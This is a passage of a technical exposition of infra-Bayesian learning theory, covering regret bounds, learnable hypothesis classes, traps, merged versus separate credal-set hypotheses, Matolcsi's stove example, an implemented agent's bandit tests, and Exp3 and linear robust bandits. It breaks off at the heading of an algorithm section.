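With 30 steps per episode, this bound is proportional to $T$ for the first billion episodes. The result also holds for robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action leads to a credal set over next states and rewards, because such a process amounts to a game against an opponent who chooses from the sets. Appel and Kosoy give this as their reason for using the guaranteed value. In the matching game the guaranteed value is 1/2, and a player who tosses a hidden coin at the last step attains it from the first episode.

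The lower standard can be too lenient. If the opponent made the same moves in every episode, a player could soon learn to win every time, yet the guaranteed value of the game would still be 1/2. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) points out that, for a fixed opponent, one can get round this by applying Tian and colleagues' bound to a different game, whose guaranteed value equals what the best reply to that opponent would earn. In infra-Bayesian terms, a narrower hypothesis is also true, and low regret against it guarantees more reward. The paper also introduces a stricter standard, the empirical Nash value, which does not require switching games. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, showed that with $S$ states and $A$ actions a learner can keep regret against this standard to order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$,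 up to logarithmic factors, whatever the opponent does. So a learner can meet some standards between the guaranteed value and hindsight without exponentially many episodes.

### Two definitions of a learnable class

Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ learnable if there are an algorithm $\pi$ and an exponent $p<1$ such that

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=O(T^p).$$

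Average regret then falls at least as fast as $T^{p-1}$, up to a constant. If the constant is 1, bringing average regret down to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds when $p$ is 1/2 and 100 million when $p$ is 3/4. The algorithm may depend on $T$, but a learner who doesn't know how long the task will last can run it for one round, restart it for two, then for four, and so on. This multiplies the bound only by a constant.

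Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses a definition for agents with no last round. Such an agent values a history at

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent cares mainly about the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 corresponds to a working life of about 100 rounds. Each hypothesis is a crisp causal law $\Lambda$, the map from policies to credal sets over histories. If $V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)$ is the guaranteed value of policy $\pi$ under this law, then regret is

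$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_\gamma(\pi',\Lambda)-V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda).$$

A class is learnable in this sense if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, whose regret against every law in the class goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Regret has the same form in both definitions, since subtracting the lowest reward is the same as taking the largest shortfall. Appel and Kosoy's definition is stricter because it requires a uniform bound, meaning one that covers the whole class, and a rate. Under the discounted definition, some hypotheses may take far longer to learn than others.

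An infinite row of arms shows the difference. Under hypothesis $n$, arm $n$ always gives reward 1 and the others may do anything. A learner can start at arm 1 and move to the next arm whenever the current one fails to give reward 1. If hypothesis $n$ is true, the learner moves at most $n-1$ times, so its total regret is below $n$, which is negligible over a long enough horizon. But for any fixed $T$, if the true hypothesis is about an arm far beyond the first $T$, the learner may get no reward in the first $T$ steps. No algorithm avoids this, so the class is learnable in the discounted sense but not in the uniform one.

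David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) shows that, under the discounted definition, a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subclasses are. The proof lists the hypotheses in order. For each $\gamma$, the agent uses a policy that has regret below $1/n$ against each of the first $n$ hypotheses, with $n$ as large as that $\gamma$ allows. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $n$ grows without limit, so the first $n$ hypotheses eventually include any given one.

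Finite classes are easy to learn when nothing carries over between rounds. The learner can treat the best action under each of its $n$ hypotheses as an arm of an adversarial bandit. A true hypothesis guarantees the value of its best action in every round, so a learner that earns nearly as much as the best arm has regret of at most order $\sqrt{nT}$ against that guaranteed value. But this method is blind trial and error, so, as in agnostic learning, the number of rounds needed grows with the size of the class, even if the hypotheses differ only in one parameter that a few observations could determine.

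### Optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

An agent can also weight its hypotheses instead of trying to do well against all of them equally. If a prior $\zeta$ gives law $\Lambda_i$ the weight $\zeta_i$, the prior-weighted regret of a policy is

$$\sum_i\zeta_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda_i).$$

A policy that minimises this sum is called infra-Bayes optimal. It also maximises the weighted average of guaranteed values, because the best guaranteed value under each law does not depend on what the agent does.

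Gelb proves that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. Two policies that agree for the first $n$ rounds can differ in value by at most $\gamma^n$, the total weight that discounting leaves for later rounds. This bound holds in every environment, so it also holds for guaranteed values and their weighted average. Some sequence of policies has weighted averages that approach the highest possible level. There are finitely many ways to act in the first $n$ rounds, so infinitely many of these policies agree on those rounds. Repeating the argument among those policies for larger $n$ gives a single limiting policy, which attains the highest level by the $\gamma^n$ bound.

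The second theorem links optimality to learning. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law in it a positive weight, then any family of infra-Bayes optimal policies learns the class. By assumption some family $\pi_\gamma$ learns it. An optimal policy $\pi^*_\gamma$ has prior-weighted regret no higher than that of $\pi_\gamma$, and no term in the sum is negative, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi^*_\gamma,\Lambda_i)\;\le\;\frac1{\zeta_i}\sum_j\zeta_j\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda_j).$$

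It remains to show that the sum on the right goes to 0. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, finitely many laws have all but at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight. Regret against each of these laws goes to 0, and the other laws contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the sum, because regret is at most 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

The theorem follows the classical one for Bayesian agents, which Gelb covers in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*. The factor $1/\zeta_i$ limits its practical use. If prior-weighted regret is 0.0001, regret against a law with weight 0.001 may be as high as 0.1. An optimal policy exists, but finding it is usually computationally infeasible, so most work in the area is on finding algorithms with low regret instead. The theorem also assumes that the class is learnable, and some very small classes aren't.

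### Traps

A trap is an action whose harm cannot be undone. Suppose a machine pays 0.5 per round and has a switch that can be thrown only once. Under one hypothesis, throwing the switch makes the machine pay 1 per round forever. Under the other, it breaks the machine, which then pays nothing. Throwing the switch at once gives regret 0.5 if the machine breaks, and never throwing it gives regret 0.5 if it would have raised the payout. Tossing a coin, or waiting until half of the discounted future has passed, gives regret 0.25 under either hypothesis. No policy can guarantee a lower regret under both, and a $\gamma$ closer to 1 doesn't help because the switch's effect is permanent.

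Both hypotheses here are ordinary environments, so infra-Bayesian theory inherits this difficulty from classical theory. Matolcsi considers traps a serious gap in both theories, since the real world is full of them, death being the obvious example. The two-hypothesis class still has an optimal policy, but it depends entirely on the prior. If the prior gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that the switch improves things, the agent throws it, but at 0.4 the agent never does and so never learns whether it would have helped. Merging the two hypotheses into one that allows either outcome would remove the regret only by lowering the guaranteed value it is measured against.

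Researchers usually rule out traps by assumption. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses constrain each round separately, so no mistake can reduce what a true hypothesis guarantees for the future. If a round is a whole episode, an irreversible mistake can do harm only until that episode ends. For processes that never reset, researchers often assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does within the limits of the hypothesis.

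The environment may still contain traps that are not counted in regret. Suppose the bridge is on time with probability 0.8 until the commuter first uses the tunnel, then with probability 0.6 forever after. The hypothesis that the bridge's probability is always at least 0.8 is therefore false. If the best true hypothesis guarantees 0.6, a commuter who tries the tunnel once has almost no regret, even though the probability of arriving on time is 0.2 lower on every later day.

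### Is a prior over sets one layer too many?

In a discussion of Gelb's exposition, a reader objected that prior-weighted regret mixes three levels of uncertainty: probabilities over laws, Knightian uncertainty within each law, and probabilities again within each environment. The reader found it strange to treat the choice of law as random and then assume the worst within it.

Kosoy gave four replies. First, classical theory already uses both prior-weighted and worst-case (uniform) regret, and the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. Second, prior-weighted regret is optional, and Kosoy's papers with regret bounds use only uniform regret. Third, a researcher who dislikes using a single prior can have Knightian uncertainty about the hypotheses too, and this gives a more general notion of regret that includes the other two as special cases. Fourth, if performance means the weighted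 average of guaranteed values, then prior-weighted regret is exactly the gap in performance between the agent and an ideal agent who is told the true hypothesis, so it measures how well the agent learns.

The reader then asked what could justify probabilities over laws when the truth lies outside all of them. Kosoy answered that the class probably contains some informative law that coarsely describes the truth, and that one can get weights by coarsening the members of a simplicity prior. The weights can also be read as setting how much regret is allowed under each hypothesis, with more allowed where the weight is small. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, so an agent with a rich class cannot expect one regret bound to cover all of them. This reading seems easier to defend because it doesn't require believing that laws are drawn at random. The learning theorem holds for any positive weights,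 so a poor choice slows the agent down but does not stop it from eventually learning.

Pathak suggested keeping the classical notion of regret, which compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment, and using a credal set to express the agent's uncertainty about which environment that is. The reply was that this does not address non-realizability. Consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly in a string where every other bit is 0 and the rest are arbitrary. The best policy for any particular string guesses every bit correctly and earns 1 per round. If the arbitrary bits come from coin flips, no learner can expect to average more than 3/4 per round, so classical regret grows by at least 1/4 per round on average and the class is unlearnable. Infra-Bayesian regret instead compares the agent with the best value it can guarantee, which is an expected 3/4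 per round. The agent can achieve this by guessing 0 for the predictable bits and tossing a hidden coin for the others.

### How much the guarantee adds

Matolcsi's main concern was whether low regret makes an agent behave sensibly in environments that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. In a version of his example with rewards, an agent earns 10 points in each round if a light is green and 1 point if it keeps its hand off a hot stove. The agent can't affect the light. One absurd policy is to touch the stove as long as the light alternates between green and red, and never again once the pattern breaks.

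If the agent's hypotheses are fixed probabilities of green, this policy has very low regret. Under any fixed probability, an alternating pattern soon ends, and the expected number of touches is below three. But if the light actually alternates, the agent burns its hand in every round, and classical theory does not cover this case because no hypothesis in the class is true.

Replacing the fixed probabilities with ranges does not remove the flaw. An alternating light is green with probability 1 in one round and 0 in the next, so the only true hypothesis is the range from 0 to 1, which guarantees only 1 point per round. The flawed agent averages 5 points, so it has no regret against that guarantee, although it could have averaged 6. Nature could hold the agent to 1 point by keeping the light red, whereas triggering the flaw requires green lights, which let the agent score more.

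A richer class of hypotheses can rule out this flaw. Suppose it includes the hypothesis that the light is green in every other round, which guarantees an average of 6 points per round. The flawed agent now has a regret of 1 per round, so no low-regret policy can have this flaw. The hypothesis does not have to describe the pattern completely. Suppose the flaw is triggered by a sequence in which the light is red in round $n$ exactly when $n$ is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1). A model with finitely many states cannot reproduce this sequence. But the hypothesis that the light is green whenever $n$ is divisible by 4 or 9 is simple, and it guarantees about 4.33 points per round because it covers a third of all rounds. The light is actually green in about 39% of rounds, so the flawed agent earns only 3.92 points per round and has a regret of about 0.41.

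With these rewards, a true hypothesis excludes the flaw if the actual share of green rounds exceeds the share it guarantees by less than a tenth. How the agent treats the stove therefore depends on how much of its good luck with the light it can explain. Matolcsi looked for a simple hypothesis that would cover unexplained luck in general, such as one that sets a minimum for the average reward from everything outside the agent's control. If the average is taken over a fixed number of rounds, a long enough run of red will eventually falsify the hypothesis, even when half of all rounds are green. If it is taken over the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to mention $\gamma$, and learning may become impossible. For example, if a hypothesis claims that a stove turns things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, the agent can test this only by being burned for that long.

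Choosing an infra-Bayes optimal policy does not solve the problem either. Suppose the light flashes a coded promise of a long run of green if the agent touches the stove until round 1,000. When the promise fails, the light flashes a larger one for round 10,000. If the prior gives hypotheses in which these promises are true much more weight than any other explanation of the code, the agent may comply for a substantial part of its life. Matolcsi admits that such a prior is contrived and thinks a prior that favours simple hypotheses might avoid the problem, but it might do so for a Bayesian agent as well. He concludes that infra-Bayesian theory improves on classical guarantees but probably needs a very broad class of detailed hypotheses. He doubts that anyone can say which classes are both broad enough and realistic.

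Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as any agent must to learn. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Kosoy also thought it likely that a prior can be both rich and tractable, citing the success of deep learning in many domains, and suggested that an agent could handle a larger space of hypotheses by representing them symbolically.

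Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring. It had been burned many times, and it lost its guarantee of good behaviour because of unrelated events in the outside world. Kosoy granted that a regret bound doesn't rule this out, but argued that natural algorithms would not do it. A typical one picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if doing so is optimal under some plausible hypothesis.

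Kosoy also looked for a stricter requirement that would rule out the flaw. A policy is robustly optimal if it is the limit of policies that are best when a little random noise disturbs the environment. Noise would occasionally produce the surprises that the flawed policy handles badly, so a robustly optimal policy has to handle them well. Kosoy considered requiring the agent to converge to such a policy for the true hypothesis, but saw that this makes no sense in general, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose one action has no penalty, another has a penalty of 0.1, and each good signal from the environment is worth 1. Under the vacuous hypothesis, the only robustly optimal policy is to always take the first action. A narrower hypothesis, on which the second action brings good signals, may also be true, and under it the agent should take the second action, so no policy is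 robustly optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove, since there will always be some hypothesis on which doing so helps elsewhere.

The agent in Matolcsi's example touches the stove in every round as long as the light alternates, whereas exploration can explain only an occasional burn. A regret bound rules out this behavior only when the class contains a true hypothesis that accounts for enough of the green lights. Kosoy's argument about natural algorithms may well be right, but it depends on how those algorithms choose their actions, and low regret alone does not imply its conclusion.

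## One wide set or a class of narrower ones: when a single bad model blocks action

A class of hypotheses rich enough to explain most of what happens will also contain some very bleak ones. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, an introduction for beginners, worried that an agent that allows for every possible environment should behave as if it lived in the worst one, and would then do some very strange things. The reply was that the agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, and each hypothesis is itself a set of environments. The agent takes the worst case within each set, not across the whole collection. A designer who wants to allow for a new possibility can therefore either widen an existing set or add a separate hypothesis, and the two choices can lead to opposite behaviour.

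### Acting or waiting

Suppose an agent chooses in every round between waiting, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and acting, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Under hypothesis A, the probability that acting gives 1 is at least 0.7 in every round. Under hypothesis B, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1 and can change from round to round.

To merge the two into one hypothesis, the designer takes the smallest convex set that contains both ranges. A's range lies inside B's, so the result is B. Acting then guarantees only 0, so the agent always waits. No evidence could change this, because even after a thousand successes in a row, the next round's probability of success could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is zero because waiting earns 0.5 per round, the most that any policy can guarantee under B. If acting would have earned 0.7 per round, the agent loses 0.2 per round,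 but its regret doesn't include that loss.

If the designer keeps A and B as separate hypotheses, the agent needs low regret against both. B is true whatever happens, so the agent must never fall far below 0.5 per round. If A is also true, it must average close to 0.7. One policy that achieves this is to act until failures outnumber successes by ten, then wait forever. If the agent stops after $n$ actions, it has succeeded $n/2-5$ times, while waiting would have earned $n/2$, so it has earned exactly 5 less than it would have by waiting. If it never stops, the shortfall stays below 5. Regret against B is therefore at most 5 for any sequence of successes and failures.

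If A is true, successes tend to pull ahead. By the standard calculation for a gambler with favourable odds, the probability that failures ever get ten ahead is at most

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{10}\approx 0.0002.$$

Stopping by mistake reduces the reward by 0.2 per round, so over 10,000 rounds the regret against A is at most about 0.4. The table shows the expected total reward over those rounds in two possible environments.

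| Hypotheses the agent uses | Acting pays with probability 0.7 | Acting never pays |
|---|---|---|
| A and B merged (the same as B alone) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| A alone | 7,000 | 0 |
| A and B as separate hypotheses | about 7,000 | 4,995 |

B does not constrain what happens when the agent acts, but it is worth including in the class because the agent must go back to waiting to keep its regret against B low. A longer task requires a margin somewhat above ten, but the margin only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

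An opponent who knew this policy could try to exploit it by letting the agent succeed 1,000 times in a row and then making it fail ever after. The agent would act another 1,010 times before giving up. Over those 2,010 rounds it would collect 1,000, only 5 less than it would have collected by waiting. The loss is small because the agent keeps acting through so many failures only if the opponent has first let it succeed many times.

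Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses similar bookkeeping to prove that robust bandits with finitely many arms are always learnable in the discounted sense. The agent plays whichever arm has the best average so far and occasionally tries the others, at a rate that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Under a true hypothesis, the arm with the best guaranteed value will average at least that value in the long run. The agent prefers another arm only while that arm's average is higher, so deceiving the agent about an arm cannot push the agent's long-run average below the guarantee.

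Matolcsi's *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes the same process informally. An agent has to predict a string of bits chosen by an opponent, "Murphy", who knows its policy and obeys some unknown law. At first the agent guesses at random. It notices that it can always predict every fourth bit, so it acts as if the law fixed those bits, and it is ready to change its mind when the predictions start to fail. The early successes give the agent a reason to rely on a narrower hypothesis for as long as they last. Although Matolcsi writes that they rule out a Murphy with no constraints, they strictly don't, because an unconstrained opponent may also let the agent win.

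### Averaging hypotheses is different from merging them

An agent with a prior over A and B does in a sense combine them into one set, which makes the difference from merging easy to miss. In the podcast interview published by Filan (2021), Kosoy described two equivalent ways to evaluate a choice. The agent can take the prior-weighted average of guaranteed values. Or it can pick one distribution from each set, average the distributions, and collect the results of every possible way of picking into a new set. With prior weights $\zeta_i$ and credal sets $C_i$,

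$$\sum_i\zeta_i\min_{\mu\in C_i}\mathbb E_\mu[r]\;=\;\min_{\mu\in C_\zeta}\mathbb E_\mu[r],\qquad C_\zeta=\Big\{\sum_i\zeta_i\mu_i:\ \mu_i\in C_i\Big\}.$$

Merging replaces the weighted average on the left with the lowest of the separate minima. With equal weights on A and B, the averaged set allows acting to succeed with any probability from 0.35 to 1, whereas the lowest probability in the merged set is 0. The weights affect only the averaged set. If A has weight $\zeta$ and one round remains, acting is worth $0.7\zeta$, so the agent acts if $\zeta$ is above 5/7.

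With many rounds ahead, the agent needs far less confidence in A. Suppose it acts until failures outnumber successes by ten. Over 10,000 rounds, this policy gains about 2,000 relative to always waiting if A is true, and loses at most 5 if B is true. It therefore beats always waiting once A's weight exceeds about 0.0025.

This works only if the agent averages over whole histories, pairing one environment allowed by A with one allowed by B. If it instead applied the range from 0.35 to 1 as a fresh constraint in every round, it would again have a single wide hypothesis and would wait forever.

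### When one trial is enough to lose everything

The separate hypotheses helped because the agent lost only half a point when an action failed. In a modified version of B, the first action may break the machine, after which neither acting nor waiting ever earns any reward again. This version still guarantees 0.5 per round to an agent that never acts.

Before its first action the agent sees the same thing in either case, namely that waiting pays 0.5. Let $q$ be the expected share of all rounds that come from the first action onwards. This share is the same in an environment where acting pays 0.7 and in one where acting breaks the machine. Average regret is then

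$$\text{at least }0.2\,(1-q)\text{ against A},\qquad \text{at least }0.5\,q\text{ against B}.$$

Regret is high under B when $q$ is high and under A when $q$ is low. The best compromise is $q=2/7$, which gives an average regret of 1/7 per round under both. No policy does better, and a longer task does not help because acting is now a trap. If the machine recovered after 50 rounds, a trial would add more regret than before, but that regret, averaged over all rounds, would still approach zero as the task got longer.

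Keeping A and B apart therefore no longer gives the learner a safe way to find out whether A is true.

### The meteor objection

Critics of worst-case reasoning often point to disasters unrelated to the decision at hand. A reader of the 2020 posts imagined someone playing a multi-armed bandit while a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment. The worst case is death, whichever arm the player chooses. The reader wanted to ignore the meteor and count only the winnings, but recognized that ignoring a possibility can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on whether that possibility would make things worse or better.

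One reply was that the theory already produces something close to this if the meteor has its own hypothesis. Give a weight of 0.95 to "the bandit behaves normally" and 0.05 to "anything could happen". The second hypothesis has the same guaranteed value for every arm, so it adds the same amount to each and cannot change which is best. In general, the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$ when

$$\sum_i\zeta_i\big(f^{M_i}(a)-f^{M_i}(b)\big)>0,$$

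and a hypothesis under which all actions do equally well contributes nothing to this sum. That includes hypotheses under which everything turns out wonderfully whatever the agent does.

The reader answered that a meteor doesn't make all actions equal. Pleasures and tearful goodbyes keep some of their value, so a maximin agent would spend much of its time on goodbyes. The second reply conceded this for an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, but not for one that gives the meteor hypothesis a small weight.

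Suppose, with invented numbers, that playing the best arm is worth 0.7 in a normal world and 0 if a meteor may strike, while saying goodbye is worth 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. If the two hypotheses are merged into one set, playing guarantees 0 and saying goodbye guarantees 0.1, so the agent says goodbye every day. If they are kept separate, with weights of 0.95 for the normal world and 0.05 for the meteor, playing is worth 0.665 and saying goodbye 0.385, so the agent plays. It would switch to goodbyes only if the meteor hypothesis had a weight above 0.75.

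The meteor hypothesis still has some influence. If the agent can phone its parents before playing, and doing so loses 0.002 in a normal world and gains 0.1 with the meteor, it will call, because the expected gain of 0.005 exceeds the expected loss of 0.0019. A hypothesis with a small weight can thus change the agent's choice when its options are otherwise nearly equal, or when the choice matters enormously under that hypothesis. A Bayesian who takes unlikely disasters seriously behaves the same way, and for the phone call this seems quite sensible.

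Another reader asked why anyone should choose a policy by its worst case, when in the worst case one has a fatal stroke within seconds. The answer was that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. Pessimism then applies only to what the agent cannot learn. This answer is convincing for strokes that the agent's choices do not affect, though those would not change how policies compare anyway. If some untried action might cause a fatal stroke, the agent faces a trap and cannot safely learn the limit from experience.

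A reviewer of the theory wondered whether assuming the best within each set would work just as well. The argument for assuming the worst was that low regret then guarantees a minimum reward under every true hypothesis, and that assuming the best gives no comparable guarantee. Under B in its original form, an agent that assumed the best would act in every round, even if acting was never worthwhile.

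### What an implemented agent did

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published a program for updating sets of affine measures and tested it on several small problems. They first gave the agent a set with one member, which contained the same grid of possible success probabilities that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. In four two-armed bandits with fixed probabilities, the two agents behaved identically when they used the same random numbers, as the theory predicts.

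In the next test, arm 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round by an unknown mechanism. The infra-Bayesian agent knew only the ranges, so it always chose arm 2, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. Its largest possible expected loss compared with the better arm is 0.3 per round, when arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4. An agent that always chose arm 1 could lose 0.5 per round. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesians who were certain that the probabilities were at one corner of the allowed region, and some of these chose arm 1. They note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also have chosen arm 2, so the test shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior.

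The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 gave more reward round after round, because its designers gave it one wide set, this pair of ranges, as its only hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, because an adversary might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. That is right for an agent with no other hypothesis. But an agent with further hypotheses, such as "arm 1 always gives a reward with probability at least 0.6", could try arm 1 and go back to arm 2 once its total reward from arm 1 had fallen a few points behind 0.4 per round. As in the example of acting and waiting, an adversary could not make the agent lose more than a few points this way.

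Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It took only that box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal for the payoffs used.

The trap bandit comes closest to the question of whether to act or wait. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with 100 rounds and a trap probability of 0.01. With those values, choosing the worse arm throughout a safe run gives a regret of $100\times0.4=40$, and each pull of the trapped arm in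 a risky world adds an average regret of $1000\times0.01-0.4=9.6$.

The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent shared their prior over which arm was better, but treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty, which puts the safe and risky models into one set. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for the actual world, a stricter standard than the guaranteed value. The table gives results for agents that always chose the action that looked best at the time.

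| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm, while the misinformed Bayesian's corresponds to about 63 pulls. With these rewards, a Bayesian prefers the trapped arm whenever the probability of a risky world is below 4%. Every pull without a catastrophe lowers that probability, so a Bayesian who starts at 1% keeps pulling it until the first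 catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This barely helped the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret was still 595.2.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to take the worse arm in all but one round. Its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with the right prior. The rare risky runs do not make up for this. Each adds roughly 600 to the Bayesian's regret, but they are only 1% of runs, so they raise its average by only about 6.

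A longer run would not help the merged agent. The worse arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so choosing it gives the agent no evidence about which world it is in. In a safe world, the agent keeps losing 0.4 per round for as long as the run lasts. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, growing in proportion to the number of rounds, but consider them better than the classical ones.

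Keeping the two models separate would remove this linear loss if the agent aimed for low regret against each. If it only assigned them prior weights, it would become the Bayesian agent again, since neither model leaves anything unspecified once the agent has a prior over which arm is better. An agent aiming for low regret could learn which arm is better, choose it until the first catastrophe, and then switch permanently to the other. In a safe world, this agent loses almost nothing. In a risky one, the first catastrophe comes after 100 pulls on average, so the expected loss is about 960 however long the task lasts. The merged agent's loss in a safe world exceeds 960 after 2,400 rounds. In a task of 100 rounds, it can lose only 40, so its caution is easier to defend, and a catastrophe that does no lasting harm to the bandit still works much like a trap.

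The trap bandit also provides little evidence about realizability, because every agent in it had the true world among its models. The misinformed Bayesian failed because its prior was bad.

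## An optimistic learner for robust bandits

An agent that keeps its hypotheses separate must still choose which to act on. When there are few arms, it can avoid this choice by using a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, which does well without any hypotheses.

### Finitely many arms

The algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each of its $K$ arms and draws an arm with probability roughly proportional to its weight, plus a little uniform exploration. If it draws an arm that had probability $p$ and receives reward $r$, it multiplies that arm's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with $r/p$. Dividing by $p$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm tries some arms. For example, an arm that always gives a reward of 0.6 and is drawn a quarter of the time gets a credit of 2.4 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, which averages 0.6.

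Up to a logarithmic factor, Exp3 earns within order $\sqrt{KT}$ of what any single arm would have earned against the same reward assignments. A true hypothesis $M$ guarantees the value of its best arm $a^*$ in every round, so if $r_t(a^*)$ is the reward that $a^*$ would have brought in round $t$, then

$$T\,f^M(a^*)\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t(a^*)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]+O\big(\sqrt{KT\ln K}\big).$$

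So Exp3 has low regret against every true hypothesis at once, even though it does not take the hypotheses as input. Kosoy notes that some algorithms designed for repeated matrix games, a special case of robust bandits, did better than Exp3 in experiments but have no better proven bounds.

One could also run Exp3 on a grid of points from a continuum of arms. If rewards and credal sets change gradually with the arm, some grid point guarantees nearly as much as the best arm. The traffic planner with two junctions has four light durations to set, so ten values for each give 10,000 arms and regret of order $100\sqrt T$. With ten junctions and twenty durations, the grid has $10^{20}$ points, and the planner would need more than $10^{20}$ days. To do better, the planner must learn about many settings from the results of one, which requires assumptions about how the hypotheses are built.

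### Four assumptions about the hypotheses

Kosoy makes four such assumptions, which together generalise the linear bandit. In the discussion *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy gave the usual reason for starting with linear models, that they are simple enough that theorists know how to prove things about them. An outcome is now a vector $y$ in a closed, bounded, convex set $D$.

The first assumption is that a hypothesis constrains only the expected outcome. For each arm $a$ there is a set of allowed expectations, and $M(a)$ contains every distribution whose expectation lies in that set. The traffic planner's hypothesis has this form. Adding coordinates to the outcome makes this assumption less restrictive. For example, if the outcome records a reward $r$ as the list $r, r^2, \dots, r^n$, a hypothesis can constrain the reward's variance and higher moments as well as its mean.

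The constraints must also be equations. The allowed expectations for arm $a$ are $L(a)\cap D$, where $L(a)$ is a flat (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent). This excludes the commuter's hypothesis that the bridge is on time with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. When the outcome is a single number, a hypothesis can only fix its expectation exactly or leave it completely open. Kosoy adopted this assumption because it makes the proof much easier, but also reports that simple classes built from inequalities often had poor regret bounds.

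The third assumption concerns the reward $r(a,y)$, which must be convex in the outcome and must not change faster than the outcome does (it is 1-Lipschitz). Convexity means that the reward of an average outcome is never more than the average of the rewards, so a learner that tracks only average outcomes cannot overestimate what it has earned. If the reward isn't convex, one can replace it with

$$\tilde r(a,y)=\min_{\mu:\ \mathbb E_\mu[y']=y}\mathbb E_\mu[r(a,y')],$$

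the lowest expected reward of any distribution with mean $y$. This replacement is convex and leaves every guaranteed value unchanged. It may be steeper than the original, however, in which case the regret bound gets worse, or it may even have no finite limit on its slope, and then the bound does not apply.

Finally, the hypotheses must fit together linearly. Each one corresponds to a vector $z$ in a space $Z$ of dimension $D_Z$, and its flat for arm $a$ is the set of solutions of

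$$F(a,z,y)=0,$$

where $F$ is linear in $z$ for fixed $y$, linear in $y$ for fixed $z$, and continuous in $a$. To make room for constants, outcome vectors carry one extra coordinate that always equals 1. In the traffic example, let $q$ be the expected crossing traffic and $s$ the expected total of leisure trips. The hypothesis vector is $z=(q,s,1)$, and the equations are

$$z_3\,y_X-z_1=0,\qquad z_3\,(y_B+y_C)-z_2=0.$$

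Here $D_Z$ is 3 and $D_W$, the number of equations, is 2. No equation may be redundant, and every hypothesis must allow at least one expected outcome for every arm.

Learning is feasible because $F$ is linear in $z$. Once the learner has played arm $a$ many times and seen an average outcome $\bar y$, the condition $F(a,z,\bar y)=0$ is a set of linear equations in the unknown $z$. Data from one arm therefore narrows down the possible values of $z$, which also describes all the other arms. The reward can still change sharply from one arm to the next, as it can for the traffic planner.

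### How the algorithm works

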